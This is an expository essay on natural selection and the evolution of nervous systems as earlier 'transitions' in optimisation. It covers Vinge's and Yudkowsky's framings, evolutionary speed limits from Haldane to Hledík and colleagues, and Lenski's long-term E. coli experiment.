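# Natural selection and the evolution of brains as earlier transitions in intelligence

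## The claim and the terms it uses

Life on Earth has found working designs in more than one way. Natural selection produced every organism, starting from the first things that copied themselves imperfectly. Some organisms evolved nervous systems and could change their behaviour through experience. Some became able to predict an action's results before taking it. Humans also passed on what they learned, and went from the first farms to computers within about ten thousand years. Writers on the long-term future often treat these steps as a series in which each new way of finding designs was faster than the one before, and cite it as a reason to expect a further step to intelligent machines.

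The best-known short version comes from *Technological Singularity* (1993), which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge first presented at a NASA symposium. Vinge thought the best analogy for the arrival of machines more intelligent than people was in the evolutionary past. Animals can adapt and invent, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection, in which "the world acts as its own simulator", so the only way to test a design is to build the animal and see whether it lives or dies. Humans can run "what-if's" in their heads, so they can solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection could". Computers would run such simulations much faster still. Vinge expected the result to differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals, and said he would be surprised if the change came before 2005 or after 2030.

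The passage is only a few sentences long and is imprecise. Vinge did not measure the "thousands of times". The remark about animals is also wrong if it means individuals. A rat that falls ill after eating a strange food tends to avoid that food from then on, while selection would need many generations of rats dying to make the same aversion innate. But what the rat learned is mostly lost when it dies, so the remark is more accurate for rats as a species.

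*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the other well-known version, which is longer and more abstract. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, treats natural selection and human intelligence as two examples of an optimisation process, meaning a process that reliably produces outcomes that rank high on some criterion and would be very unlikely under random choice. His example is a car. If its parts were jumbled at random, they would almost certainly not form anything that carries a passenger, or even a cart. For natural selection the criterion is reproductive success, and for people it is whatever they want. Yudkowsky adds that neither evolution nor humans follow a fully consistent ranking, so the description is an approximation. It identifies the kind of work both do but does not specify how well they do it.

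### The cat and what made it

Yudkowsky calls the things being improved the object level and the machinery that improves them the meta level. Before humans, the object level consisted of organisms such as dinosaurs, butterflies and cats, and the meta level consisted of mutation, sexual recombination and selection. A cat's anatomy is far more complicated than the procedure "mutate, recombine, reproduce". Yudkowsky finds this unsurprising, since the procedure started by accident and took billions of years to produce the cat.

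A cat's brain belongs to both levels, because natural selection produced it, as it did the claws, and it also does the improving when the cat hunts. This double role makes brains candidates for a transition, meaning a change in what does the searching or in how it searches. Better claws change neither. Yudkowsky thinks cat brains have still had little cumulative effect on the world, because whatever a cat learns disappears when it dies. Animal brains were also narrow. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a beaver could not work out how to build a hive. On his account, human brains are the first to produce a very wide range of things and to build on earlier results.

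His word "protected" comes from programming. An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions, and a protected interpreter is one that the other program cannot alter. Yudkowsky thinks the history of life has this structure. Each adaptation opens the way to further adaptations, but mutation and selection go on underneath in much the same way as before. Likewise, each scientific discovery leads to others, while the brain stays as it was. The first person to find Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, did not become a perfect Bayesian reasoner by finding it. So the products can improve at an accelerating rate even though the process that makes them stays the same. Yudkowsky compares this to a jumper whose legs never change, but who leaps from island to island and finds that good islands tend to lie near better ones.

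Yudkowsky allows exceptions. Cells, DNA and sex were products of selection that changed how selection works, and writing and science changed how people think. He holds that such changes open new epochs in which everything goes faster. This is a large concession, because if a handful of changes to the machinery determined the speed of everything after them, then the meta level could always change, though it very seldom did. He needs the contrast for his forecast that a machine able to redesign itself would have no protected level doing the optimising. He calls the comparison analogical reasoning, good at best for qualitative predictions.

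### Natural selection

None of this requires natural selection to have a purpose. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2014), in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, quotes three conditions from the geneticist Richard Lewontin:

- Members of a species vary in their bodies and behaviour.
- The variation is partly heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- Different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

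Foresight does not appear in the list, and neither do genes or a struggle for existence.

The simplest mathematical model has two types that reproduce asexually and copy themselves exactly. If a fraction p of the population belongs to type A, and the two types leave on average a and b offspring each, then type A's fraction in the next generation is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose type A starts at 1% of the population and leaves 10% more offspring than its rival. Its share rises to about 1.1% after one generation and passes 99% after 97 generations. Selection is this fast because a 10% advantage is large.

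Godfrey-Smith shows that Lewontin's three conditions are not quite sufficient for evolution, though Lewontin presented them as sufficient. If tall individuals have slightly more offspring than short ones, but those offspring tend to be slightly shorter than their parents, all three conditions hold, yet the two effects can cancel and leave the population unchanged. Lewontin's wording also does not distinguish variants that do well because of some advantage from variants that do well by luck. Most biologists treat success by luck separately, as drift.

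An older objection applies more directly to calling selection a search. Hugo de Vries, an early geneticist, argued in the 1900s that selection is only a sieve that discards some of the variants mutation produces. Godfrey-Smith disagrees, and a simple calculation supports him for designs that need more than one step. In these cases, selection changes what later mutations have to work on. Suppose a second mutation occurs once in a million births and is useful only alongside a first. If one animal in each generation carries the first mutation, the pair will take about a million generations to appear, but if selection has already spread the first mutation to a million animals, the pair should appear about once per generation.

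### Bits, and what they leave out

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to measure optimisation. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the number of all possible outcomes, then counts how many times 1 must be halved to reach that fraction. Each halving is one bit, the information needed to decide between two equally likely options. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which a process achieves the second best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, and a quarter is two halvings, so the process scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* notes that a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits.

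"Possible outcomes" is hard to define because the score depends on what would have happened without the optimiser, and nobody knows how to specify that baseline for anything complicated. One reader of the 2023 review pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right baseline is the entire problem. There is no clear baseline for a cat, which scores an astronomical number of bits compared with random heaps of atoms but almost none compared with slightly mutated copies of its mother. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems. Bits work when the alternatives can be counted, as with DNA sequences of a fixed length, but any other use of them needs a stated baseline.

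The score also does not include time. Dovetail, a research group that studies optimisation, therefore uses "optimization power" to mean optimisation per unit of time, while Yudkowsky uses it to mean the total. Dovetail notes that the terminology has not settled. "Rate of optimisation" is a clearer name for the quantity per unit of time, which is the relevant one when somebody claims that brains are faster than evolution.

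### Three ways to be faster

A process that works by trial can raise its rate in three ways, which the literature often runs together.

Vinge's claim is mostly about **time per trial**. In natural selection, a trial takes a lifetime, or at least the part of it up to reproduction. A person who imagines stepping onto thin ice and decides against it has run a trial in a second or two.

**Trials per improvement.** Knowing where to look removes most of the trials needed to find an improvement, however much time or effort each trial takes. For example, a mechanic whose engine won't start knows not to begin with the muffler.

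**Retention.** An improvement matters in the long run only if something preserves it. Natural selection stores improvements in genes, but the cat in Yudkowsky's example stores them in its brain, so they are lost when it dies.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the last of these can matter. Suppose a slow process takes a year per trial, needs a thousand trials per improvement, and keeps every improvement. It gains one improvement every thousand years. An animal that needs just as many trials but runs them a thousand times faster gains one a year. If it lives for ten years and its young start from nothing, no animal ever gains more than ten improvements. The slow process reaches ten after ten thousand years and then moves permanently ahead.

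Trials are harder to count in a population because many happen at once. A million rabbits born in one spring are a million trials, but none can build on another's result until the next generation. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that a score in bits ignores both the total number of trials and the number that must happen in sequence. The complaint is fair, and the number of sequential trials often determines how fast optimization proceeds.

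Yudkowsky's own comparison of speeds mixes the three. He writes that natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Some of that gap comes from quick trials and some from knowing where to look. But the programmer also starts with languages, compilers and textbooks that other people spent decades making. A fair comparison would count those decades, just as it counts all of natural selection's generations.

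### Campbell and Sagan

The idea that thought and evolution work in related ways is much older than Vinge. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought proceeds by blind variation and selective retention: the thinker produces ideas without knowing which will succeed, and keeps the ones that do. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell did not cite Darwin, and drew instead on writers such as the philosopher Alexander Bain, who had published a theory of this type before Darwin published his. A blind search can also be systematic, as when someone tries a combination lock in order from 000 to 999.

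Campbell later extended the scheme into a hierarchy of eleven levels, from genetic adaptation up to science. Gary Cziko (1995), in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, illustrates its main idea with a blind man in an unfamiliar house. The man can find the door by groping along the walls, but he might fall down the stairs. With a cane he can probe ahead, and with a device that turns distances into tones he can explore the whole room without moving. He is still searching blindly, but each substitute for groping makes a trial easier and safer. Campbell thought that vision and thought were substitutes of this sort.

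Critics reply that good thinkers do not search blindly, because expertise guides them. Campbell agreed that most hypotheses are wise, but held that this wisdom reflects knowledge already gained, and so cannot explain how anyone gets beyond it. His argument seems logically right, but it does not show how much of ordinary thinking is blind. Cziko reports that Campbell did no psychological research on the question and admitted that it would be very hard to test. The disagreement affects what counts as a transition, because Vinge sees thought as an escape from the method of natural selection, while Campbell sees it as the same method with trials that take fewer resources.

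The astronomer Carl Sagan counted something else, the information that an organism stores. In *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he wrote that the first organism with more information in its brain than in its genes was an early reptile of the Carboniferous period. Athenarium's *Our bargain with nature* dates the early reptiles to about 315 million years ago. Sagan reasoned, in a passage quoted by Creatosaurus, that genes change too slowly to supply much more information than they already hold, so a species that needs more must store it elsewhere. He put human DNA at 20 billion bits, from five billion pairs of nucleotides at four bits each. But a choice among four nucleotides takes two bits, and the human genome has about three billion pairs, so the figure should be nearer 6 billion, though this error doesn't affect his argument. Sagan's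 reptile marks a threshold in storage capacity but not a transition in the sense used above, because a bigger store is not a new way of searching.

### The steps and their dates

Vinge and Yudkowsky go almost directly from natural selection to humans, and the economist Robin Hanson has built a similar series from growth rates. The biology has more steps than that.

| Step | Approximate date | What changes in the search |
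|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | About 4 billion years ago, and at least 3.5 billion | Populations begin to accumulate useful variants |
| Nervous systems and lifetime learning | Nervous systems roughly 600 million years ago, learning by association probably by 500 million | A single animal improves its own behaviour |
| Internal models | Very uncertain, perhaps within the last 300 million years | An animal predicts the result of an action before taking it |
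| Cumulative culture | Between about 3 million and a few hundred thousand years ago | Improvements outlive the individual who made them |
| Machine learning | Since the 1950s | The search runs on hardware that people designed |

The date for internal models is the weakest, since planning leaves no fossils and biologists disagree about which living animals do it.

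## Natural selection: how it began and how fast it gathers information

Natural selection could not begin until something on Earth made copies of itself. Before that, Yudkowsky points out, how common a thing was depended on how often it formed by accident and how long it lasted. Stars are easy to find because they burn for millions or billions of years. But a star that burned unusually long did not pass that quality on to later stars. Things did build on one another to some extent, since stars led to planets, and planets to pools where the ingredients of life could form. But no star or pool made slightly different copies of itself, so nothing improved step by step.

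When every attempt starts from scratch, each extra bit doubles the number of attempts needed. Chance produces a 40-bit result once in 2^40 tries, or about 1.1 trillion. A 1,000-bit result has a chance of about one in 10^301. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, and Yudkowsky would not expect to find such a result anywhere in it.

Keeping partial successes can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. Take a string of 40 binary digits with one correct setting, and suppose that each correct digit helps a little by itself. A random string has about 20 digits wrong. Someone who flips randomly chosen digits one at a time and keeps only the changes that help will reach the correct setting after about 144 flips on average. But if the string were useless until all 40 digits were right, this method would work no better than guessing. Much of the dispute about the speed of natural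 selection is about how often real genes help separately.

The first replicator's copying errors mattered much more than the number of copies it made. Yudkowsky supposes that it had one chance in 10^30 of forming and then made ten billion copies. An object picked at random would then be ten billion times likelier to be that replicator, but if every copy had been exact, nothing else would have followed. All the copies together contained far less matter than any mountain on the early Earth. But some copies had errors, and a few of the errors made better replicators. These left more copies, whose own errors produced designs close to one that already worked. Yudkowsky imagines replacing tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells. The mass of living things would collapse, but evolution would jump ahead by billions of years, and the cells would make up the lost mass by doubling repeatedly.

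Nobody knows what the first replicator was. Many researchers favour RNA, which stores information in its sequence and can also fold into shapes that speed up chemical reactions. Others think that a network of chemicals that promoted one another's formation came first. The best laboratory evidence for RNA came in 2026, when Philipp Holliger's group in Cambridge described QT45, an RNA molecule of only 45 letters that can build its complementary strand and, in a separate reaction, a copy of itself. The yield was about 0.2% after 72 days in ice, and the researchers had to supply ready-made three-letter pieces, so QT45 cannot yet sustain its own replication. Still, it suggests that the first replicator could have been small. The group began its search with random pools that could hold only a small fraction of the roughly 10^27 possible RNA sequences of that length, so QT45 is probably not the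 only one that works. Edmund Moody and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the last common ancestor of everything now alive lived about 4.2 billion years ago and already had about 2,600 proteins. If they are right, natural selection produced something like a modern bacterium within about 350 million years of the Earth's formation.

### Slope, resources and efficiency

In *Life’s Story Continues* (2008), Yudkowsky explains the speed of a search by its slope, resources and efficiency. Slope is how many small changes to the current design would improve it, and by how much. For natural selection, resources are mainly the individuals in the population, since each one is a trial. Efficiency is how much searching a process gets out of its resources, which depends on its machinery.

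An adaptation can affect more than one of these. A species that evolves a better way of digesting grass can sustain a larger population on the same land, which produces more mutations in each generation. Yudkowsky guessed that the speed of evolution would rise only with the logarithm of the population, but said he had not done the mathematics.

Theorists have done it for organisms that reproduce without sex, and the guess holds for large populations, as de Vladar and Barton (2011), in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, report. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, quote a formula for the rate at which beneficial mutations take over such a population:

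2s ln(Ns) / [ln(s/U)]²

Here N is the number of individuals, s is the advantage that each mutation gives, and U is the rate at which beneficial mutations arise. When s is 1%, going from a million individuals to a billion raises the rate of adaptation by only about 75%, because beneficial mutations in different lineages compete and most of the extra ones are lost. In small populations, where beneficial mutations arise one at a time, the rate of adaptation rises in proportion to population size.

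### Cells, DNA and sex

Cells, DNA and sex are Yudkowsky's main exceptions to the rule that selection changes organisms but not its own machinery.

Before there were cells, when a molecule made something useful, every molecule nearby could use it, including those that contributed nothing. A membrane keeps useful products close to the genes responsible for them. The genes inside also survive or perish together, so selection can favour genes that work well together, and each gene can specialise. Yudkowsky admits that it is a matter of taste whether this changes the machinery of evolution, since mutation and selection work much as before. One reader objected that membranes may simply have sped up reactions by stopping chemicals from drifting apart, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was probably the immediate advantage. Selection could not have favoured the first cells for what they would make possible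 later.

DNA separated storage from chemical work, which other molecules now do. When one RNA molecule does both jobs, a change that improves its shape may make it harder to copy. Cells also copy DNA much more accurately, and accuracy limits how much information a lineage can keep. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that selection cannot maintain a sequence much longer than about 1/μ letters, where μ is the chance of an error per letter. QT45 makes its complementary strand with about 94% accuracy per letter. At that rate the limit is roughly 17 letters, well short of QT45's own 45 letters, and only about one strand in 16 would be free of errors. Mammals make about one error per hundred million letters in each generation.

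Sex combines improvements that arose in different individuals. If two useful mutations arise in separate asexual lineages, the lineages compete, and the other mutation has to occur again in the winning lineage. With sexual recombination, a descendant can inherit both. Yudkowsky calls sex the archetype of a rare change to evolution's machinery, and biologists still disagree about how it evolved. The benefit of faster evolution in the distant future cannot explain it, because a new gene will probably disappear unless it helps its carriers within a few generations. One explanation Yudkowsky finds plausible is that offspring who differ from their parents are harder targets for parasites adapted to those parents.

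The same restriction explains why the machinery of evolution has changed so rarely. A mutation that would double the speed of evolution but leaves its first carriers with slightly fewer offspring will normally die out.

### Haldane's deaths and Kimura's bits

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the first numerical speed limit in 1957, and he counted deaths. Suppose that a fraction p of a population of N individuals carries a better variant of a gene, and that those without it are more likely to die, by a margin s. Then about s(1 − p)N individuals die in each generation who would have survived with the variant. Haldane called these selective deaths. Over the same generation, the frequency of the variant rises by about sp(1 − p). Dividing deaths by the rise in frequency gives N/p, and s has disappeared. Adding this up from a starting frequency p₀ until everyone has the variant gives

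total selective deaths ≈ N ln(1/p₀).

Strong selection kills more individuals in each generation but finishes sooner, so the total number of deaths needed for one gene variant to replace another hardly changes. If one gene copy in 10,000 has the new variant at the start, the total is 9.2 times the population when each individual has one copy of the gene, and 18.4 times in a typical case where each has two. Haldane allowed for 20 to 30 times the population and used 30. He also assumed that selective deaths could not exceed about 10% of the population per generation for long. At that rate, one replacement takes 300 generations.

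Another geneticist, Motoo Kimura, expressed the same cost as information in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined the information in an outcome by how improbable it would be by chance. A variant with frequency p and no effect on survival has probability p of spreading to the whole population by luck. When selection makes a variant at that frequency certain to spread, the gain is therefore log₂(1/p) bits. A variant that starts in one gene copy in 10,000 yields 13.3 bits, and one that starts in half the copies yields one bit. De Vladar and Barton explain that, in the simple case, this is Haldane's cost per individual, apart from a factor that converts natural logarithms to bits.

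The number of bits a population gains per generation is then its cost per generation divided by ln 2. Kimura put the cost at 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had gained about 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian period, which he dated to 500 million years ago. The two figures are consistent if an average generation lasted about a year and a half.

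### Worden's limit

A similar limit follows from family size. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky considers parents who have 16 children on average. If the population is stable, an average of two of the 16 survive and reproduce. That is one in eight, so selection can supply at most three bits per generation. With four children the limit is one bit, which Yudkowsky considers about right for mammals. The limit applies to the whole population, so these bits are divided among all the genes under selection.

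The neuroscientist Robert Worden had published a more careful version in 1995. For a species with an average of n offspring per pair, he calculated a long-term limit of about log₂(n/2) bits per generation. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) summarises the argument and defends it against later criticism.

Worden counts only information that shows in the body or behaviour of a species. If half of a population has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit. It also gains one bit if the spread of its members' weights around the average narrows from 10 kg to 5 kg. A species can exceed the limit for a short time. Moles might stop growing eyes because of a single genetic switch, while keeping all the genes for them. If their descendants moved above ground and the switch flipped back, they would regain the information for a whole eye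 almost at once. Worden therefore applies the limit only to averages over long periods.

Worden illustrates the speed with a trait that takes 40 bits to specify, such as a new sense organ, and that raises the number of offspring by 20%. The full trait would appear by chance in about one individual in a trillion, so it has to evolve in stages. He assumes ten stages of four bits, each worth a 2% advantage. About one individual in 16 has the right version of the first stage by chance, so the odds start at 1 to 15. A 2% advantage multiplies those odds by 1.02 in each generation, and Worden estimates that it takes about 130 generations for half the population to have the right version, after which the next stage can begin. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, which is 0.03 bits per generation. Waiting for the right variants to appear would slow the process further.

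The example depends heavily on the stages following one another. If the ten components were instead useful separately, and the species reproduced sexually, all ten could spread at the same time. The population would then gain the 40 bits in about 130 generations, or 0.3 bits per generation, with a total advantage still of about 20%. Worden writes that he can think of no way for sex to speed up the spread of a new trait. He is right about a single component, but sex can let many components spread together.

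### MacKay's model

In a 1999 paper and a 2003 textbook, the physicist David MacKay worked out how much this could matter. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

In a random population whose genomes each have G positions, the average individual has G/2 good positions, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the lower half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G good positions. When the survivors mate, recombination shuffles their genomes, so their offspring vary about as widely as before, but around a higher average. Removing the lower half of the offspring then raises the average by about as much again. For a genome with 100 million positions, the gain is about 4,000 good positions per generation at first. The gains shrink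 as good positions become common and less variation remains. MacKay found that if variation comes only from mutation, the gain is about one bit per generation.

Worden uses his limit to argue that human brains contain little new design. He also calls MacKay's model irrelevant to any living species. One complaint is that MacKay never defines the information properly, because only someone who already knew which positions were good could count it. Kimura's definition largely answers this. A genome with every position good has one chance in 2^G of arising at random, so it represents G bits. If the population is large enough not to lose good variants by chance, MacKay's model should reach that state in about 2√G generations, so the average gain is still about half of √G bits per generation.

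Worden's main objection is that fitness is not additive in this way. A cell gets energy through chains of chemical reactions, and if the enzyme for one step fails, the whole chain fails. He concludes that fitness is at least a product, so if one factor is zero, fitness is zero.

Multiplying effects instead of adding them does little by itself to weaken MacKay's result. If ten enzymes multiply one another's effects, a better version of any one still helps, whatever the other nine are like. MacKay's model uses only the ranking of individuals, and ranking them by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. The objection is much stronger when a part is useless without the others, or when a change helps in one genome and harms in another. Building a new protein probably often involves such changes. Shifting the average height of a population mostly does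 not, and animal breeders have long predicted the results of selection on similar traits by adding up small genetic effects. MacKay's speed is therefore much more plausible for adjusting existing traits than for producing new parts.

MacKay instead attributed the disagreement to Worden's assumption that an individual's genes fix its chance of having children in absolute terms. In MacKay's model, that chance depends on the competition. Worden thinks this assumption makes little difference to his result. MacKay died in 2016, before Worden published his reply.

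### A limit that depends on population size

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that does not require the effects of different genes on fitness to add up. They measure information by comparing many hypothetical runs of a population's history with selection to many without it. If selection makes no difference to the results, the information is zero. If selection always produces a particular letter at each of ten DNA positions, where all four letters would otherwise be equally likely, the information is 20 bits.

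Their measure applies to the genetic make-up of the whole population, the genome of one individual, or that individual's traits. The traits can never contain more information than the genome, and the genome can never contain more than the population. A limit on the information in the population therefore also limits the quantities that MacKay and Worden argued about.

The limit is easiest to understand by thinking of each birth as a draw that picks a parent. Without selection, everyone in the population has the same chance of being picked. Selection biases the draw towards fitter individuals. Hledík and colleagues use a quantity C to measure, in bits, how strongly it does so, and C is larger when individuals differ more in fitness. A population of N individuals needs N draws for the next generation, or 2N if selection affects the choice of both parents. So

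information gained per generation ≤ kNC,

where k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction with selection on both parents. When selection is weak, C is about 0.72 times the variance in relative fitness.

Under earlier limits, which did not depend on the population size N, a population could gain at most C bits, and family size keeps C small. Hledík and colleagues find that this is correct only when selection is extremely strong. If one individual in a population of 100 has a new variant and only that individual can reproduce, everyone in the next generation has the variant. The gain is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and the cost C is also 6.6 bits. Selection biased all 100 draws of a parent equally strongly, although one such draw would have been enough to choose the variant.

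Now suppose selection raises the variant's chance of eventually taking over from just 1% to 2%. The gain is only about 0.006 bits, but the total cost of selection is so much lower that the cost per bit falls nearly 100-fold. Weak selection is more efficient because it leaves the path by which a variant spreads mostly to chance and slightly changes where it ends, whereas strong selection changes the whole path, and most of that effect does not last.

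Tiny gains add up when selection acts on many positions at once. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 positions each, where a good variant at any position gave a 1% advantage. Selection kept the average position only slightly better than random, with 0.088 bits of information, but together the positions held 88 bits. The cost of selection was only 0.0012 per generation. The effects in this simulation multiplied, which is further evidence that Worden's point about products is not enough to uphold the old limit, although the simulation included no variants that were good in one genome and bad in another.

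The new limit is much higher. It allows a sexual species with an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 to gain up to 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome's capacity in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some later selection probably undid earlier gains. The proof also sets only an upper limit, which is not evidence that any population ever gained information that fast.

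### How much a genome can keep

Copying errors destroy information, so some selection is needed just to preserve what has already been gained. In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky tried to derive a limit on total complexity from this. He reasoned that each harmful mutation takes about one death to remove. With one bit of selection per generation and an error rate of one in 100 million, a mammal could then maintain about 100 million meaningful DNA letters, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter.

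Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check his argument, but the results contradicted it. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information a population could support grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which might be enough for the entire human genome. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and asked people not to cite his calculation.

De Vladar and Barton report that asexual organisms can maintain only about 1/μ genes against mutation, where μ is the mutation rate per gene, while sexual organisms with free recombination can maintain up to 1/μ². Hledík and colleagues also find the 1/μ² scaling when selection is weak and mutations are frequent in the population as a whole. Without recombination, good variants get stuck in genomes with bad ones, and the population can maintain much less information.

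*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a short account of the dispute, suggests treating only Yudkowsky's own calculation as a failure and continuing to trust the biologists he relied on. It also says that Worden's result must either be wrong or need extra assumptions, and the later work supports this. One bit per generation is a reasonable limit for asexual populations and for very strong selection, but not a general law.

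### Measuring what selection has added

The theoretical limits would be easier to judge if biologists could measure how much information a real genome contains. A common method counts the DNA letters that selection now protects, meaning those where a change usually reduces fitness, and assigns two bits to each. Selection seems to protect at least 7% of the human genome. In *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) calculate that this comes to about 49 megabytes, and explain why the method is unreliable.

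In a standard model, evolution starts from a random genome and accepts one beneficial mutation at a time until no single change would help. If the letters of the genome act independently, the population always reaches the best possible genome, and selection changes about three quarters of the letters along the way. At the other extreme, where every letter affects what every other letter does, a genome of five million letters reaches a local peak after only about 17 mutations, and any further single change makes it worse.

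At that point selection protects every letter, so the counting method gives ten million bits. But nearly all the letters are still the random ones the genome started with. The protection shows only that the letters now depend on one another.

Peck and Waxman propose a different measure, reproductive information. Let Ω be the number of possible types of organism, and Q the number that are at least as fit as the one in question. The reproductive information is log₂(Ω/Q), to within four bits. This is nearly the same formula as Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power. In the extreme case above, the final genome is fitter than its 15 million nearest neighbours, and since fitness in that model is otherwise random, it should rank in roughly the top one in 15 million of all genomes. Its reproductive information is therefore about 24 bits, far less than ten million.

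The new measure is harder to use because it requires knowing how many alternatives would do at least as well. Peck and Waxman suggest counting types of body or behaviour, which may be easier than counting genomes. Until someone does this counting for real species, estimates in megabytes mostly measure how many DNA letters selection protects.

### Haldane's limit after 2025

In the 1960s, biologists began to compare the proteins of different species, and the differences implied that genes were replaced much faster than Haldane's estimate of one per 300 generations. Kimura concluded that most of the changes had no effect on fitness and had spread by chance, which requires no selective deaths. His conclusion became the neutral theory of molecular evolution. Several later studies, however, have attributed a large share of protein changes to selection, so the conflict with Haldane's limit has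 returned.

Matheson and colleagues revisited Haldane's argument, which compared the average individual with an ideal one carrying every beneficial variant that was spreading at the time. When many variants are spreading, no such individual is likely to exist. In 1970 the geneticist Warren Ewens instead used the best individual likely to be alive, which in a population of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations above average. With this comparison, the interval between replacements falls from 300 generations to about 20 if each variant gives a 1% advantage.

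The geneticists Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein found a limit that doesn't depend on a best individual. Selective deaths must come out of surplus offspring, or the population shrinks. If each adult leaves k offspring that only selection would kill, gene replacements must be at least ln(1/p₀)/ln k generations apart, where p₀ is the new gene's starting frequency. If p₀ is 1 in 10,000 and k is 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10%, the minimum interval is 97 generations.

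Haldane had little evidence for the 10%, but later authors mostly kept it. Matheson and colleagues tested it with data on thale cress, a small weed often studied in laboratories. Other researchers had grown 517 genetic types in eight environments, which differed in location, water and crowding. Matheson and colleagues compared each type's survival with that of the best type in the same environment, and counted the excess deaths as selective. The selective share of deaths ranged from 8.5% to 95%, and was highest for crowded plants in Madrid that received little water.

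The plants grew in pots for one season, and the seeds did not have to reach good soil on their own, so more deaths in the wild would be due to chance. Thale cress also produces many more offspring than most mammals. Even so, the data show that 10% is not a general ceiling. Matheson and colleagues also found that no single formula gives the speed limit when selection acts at several stages of life, because a death at one stage can leave more room for survivors at another.

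### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest direct observation of evolution's actual speed is an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in February 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all from the same ancestral strain. The bacteria live in flasks with a small amount of glucose. Every day researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the transferred bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. That takes between six and seven doublings, so a year contains about 2,400 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive and compare with their descendants. The experiment moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory in Texas in 2022 and has passed 80,000 generations. For humans, that many generations would take about two million years.

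All 12 populations adapted quickly at first and then more slowly. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew on average about 70% faster than their ancestor when the two competed in the same flask. Barrick and colleagues sequenced bacteria from one population in 2009 and found 45 mutations after 20,000 generations. The genome has 4.6 million letters, and each can change in three ways, so specifying one particular change takes about 24 bits. Specifying all 45 takes about 1,100 bits, or 0.05 bits per generation. This estimate is probably too high, since other mutations could have had some of the same effects. The rate is close to the 0.03 in Worden's example, but that may be a coincidence, because Worden made up the advantages in his example and these bacteria do not recombine.

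The best-known change took much longer. The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to use it after about 31,500 generations and then grew much denser than the others. By then it had probably gone through about a billion mutations, enough for every possible single-letter change in its DNA to have occurred many times. More than 30,000 generations later, none of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability.

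Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived frozen ancestors of the successful population to see whether they would evolve the ability to use citrate again. They did so only rarely, and only when they came from generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations had apparently made the final step possible or at least more likely. Later sequencing showed that this step was the duplication of a stretch of DNA, which put a gene for importing citrate next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. This worked badly at first, but further mutations improved it.

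Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich showed in 2016 that the wait can be far shorter. They gave *E. coli* citrate as its only available food, and the bacteria evolved to use it in as few as 12 generations, and usually within 100. In Lenski's flasks, bacteria that used citrate weakly competed every day with others that used glucose very well. This difference in what Yudkowsky calls the slope shortened the wait by a factor of several hundred or more.

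## Nervous systems and learning within one lifetime

One of Lenski's E. coli populations took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in its flask since the first day. A box jellyfish can learn in less than eight minutes that pale stripes can mean a solid wall, without any change to its genes. Such lifetime learning is a lasting change in behaviour that comes from an individual's own experience, and it happens mostly in animals with nervous systems. Biologists still disagree about how many times nervous systems evolved.

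### One origin or two

Neurons are cells that carry electrical signals and pass them on, usually by releasing chemicals at junctions called synapses. Nearly all animals have neurons. The main exceptions are sponges and placozoans, tiny flat creatures that creep over surfaces in the sea.

For more than a century, most biologists thought that sponges were the first group to branch off from the other animals, which suggested that neurons evolved once, after that split. In 2008, a comparison of genes from 77 species by Casey Dunn and colleagues placed comb jellies as the first branch instead. Comb jellies are transparent predators that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs, and they have nerves and muscles. If they branched off first, either neurons evolved twice, or neurons evolved once and sponges and placozoans later lost them. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* reports that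 dozens of studies have since reached opposite answers, sometimes from the same data. The first two branchings may have been less than five million years apart, so few genetic changes happened between them, and some 600 million years of later changes have obscured those few.

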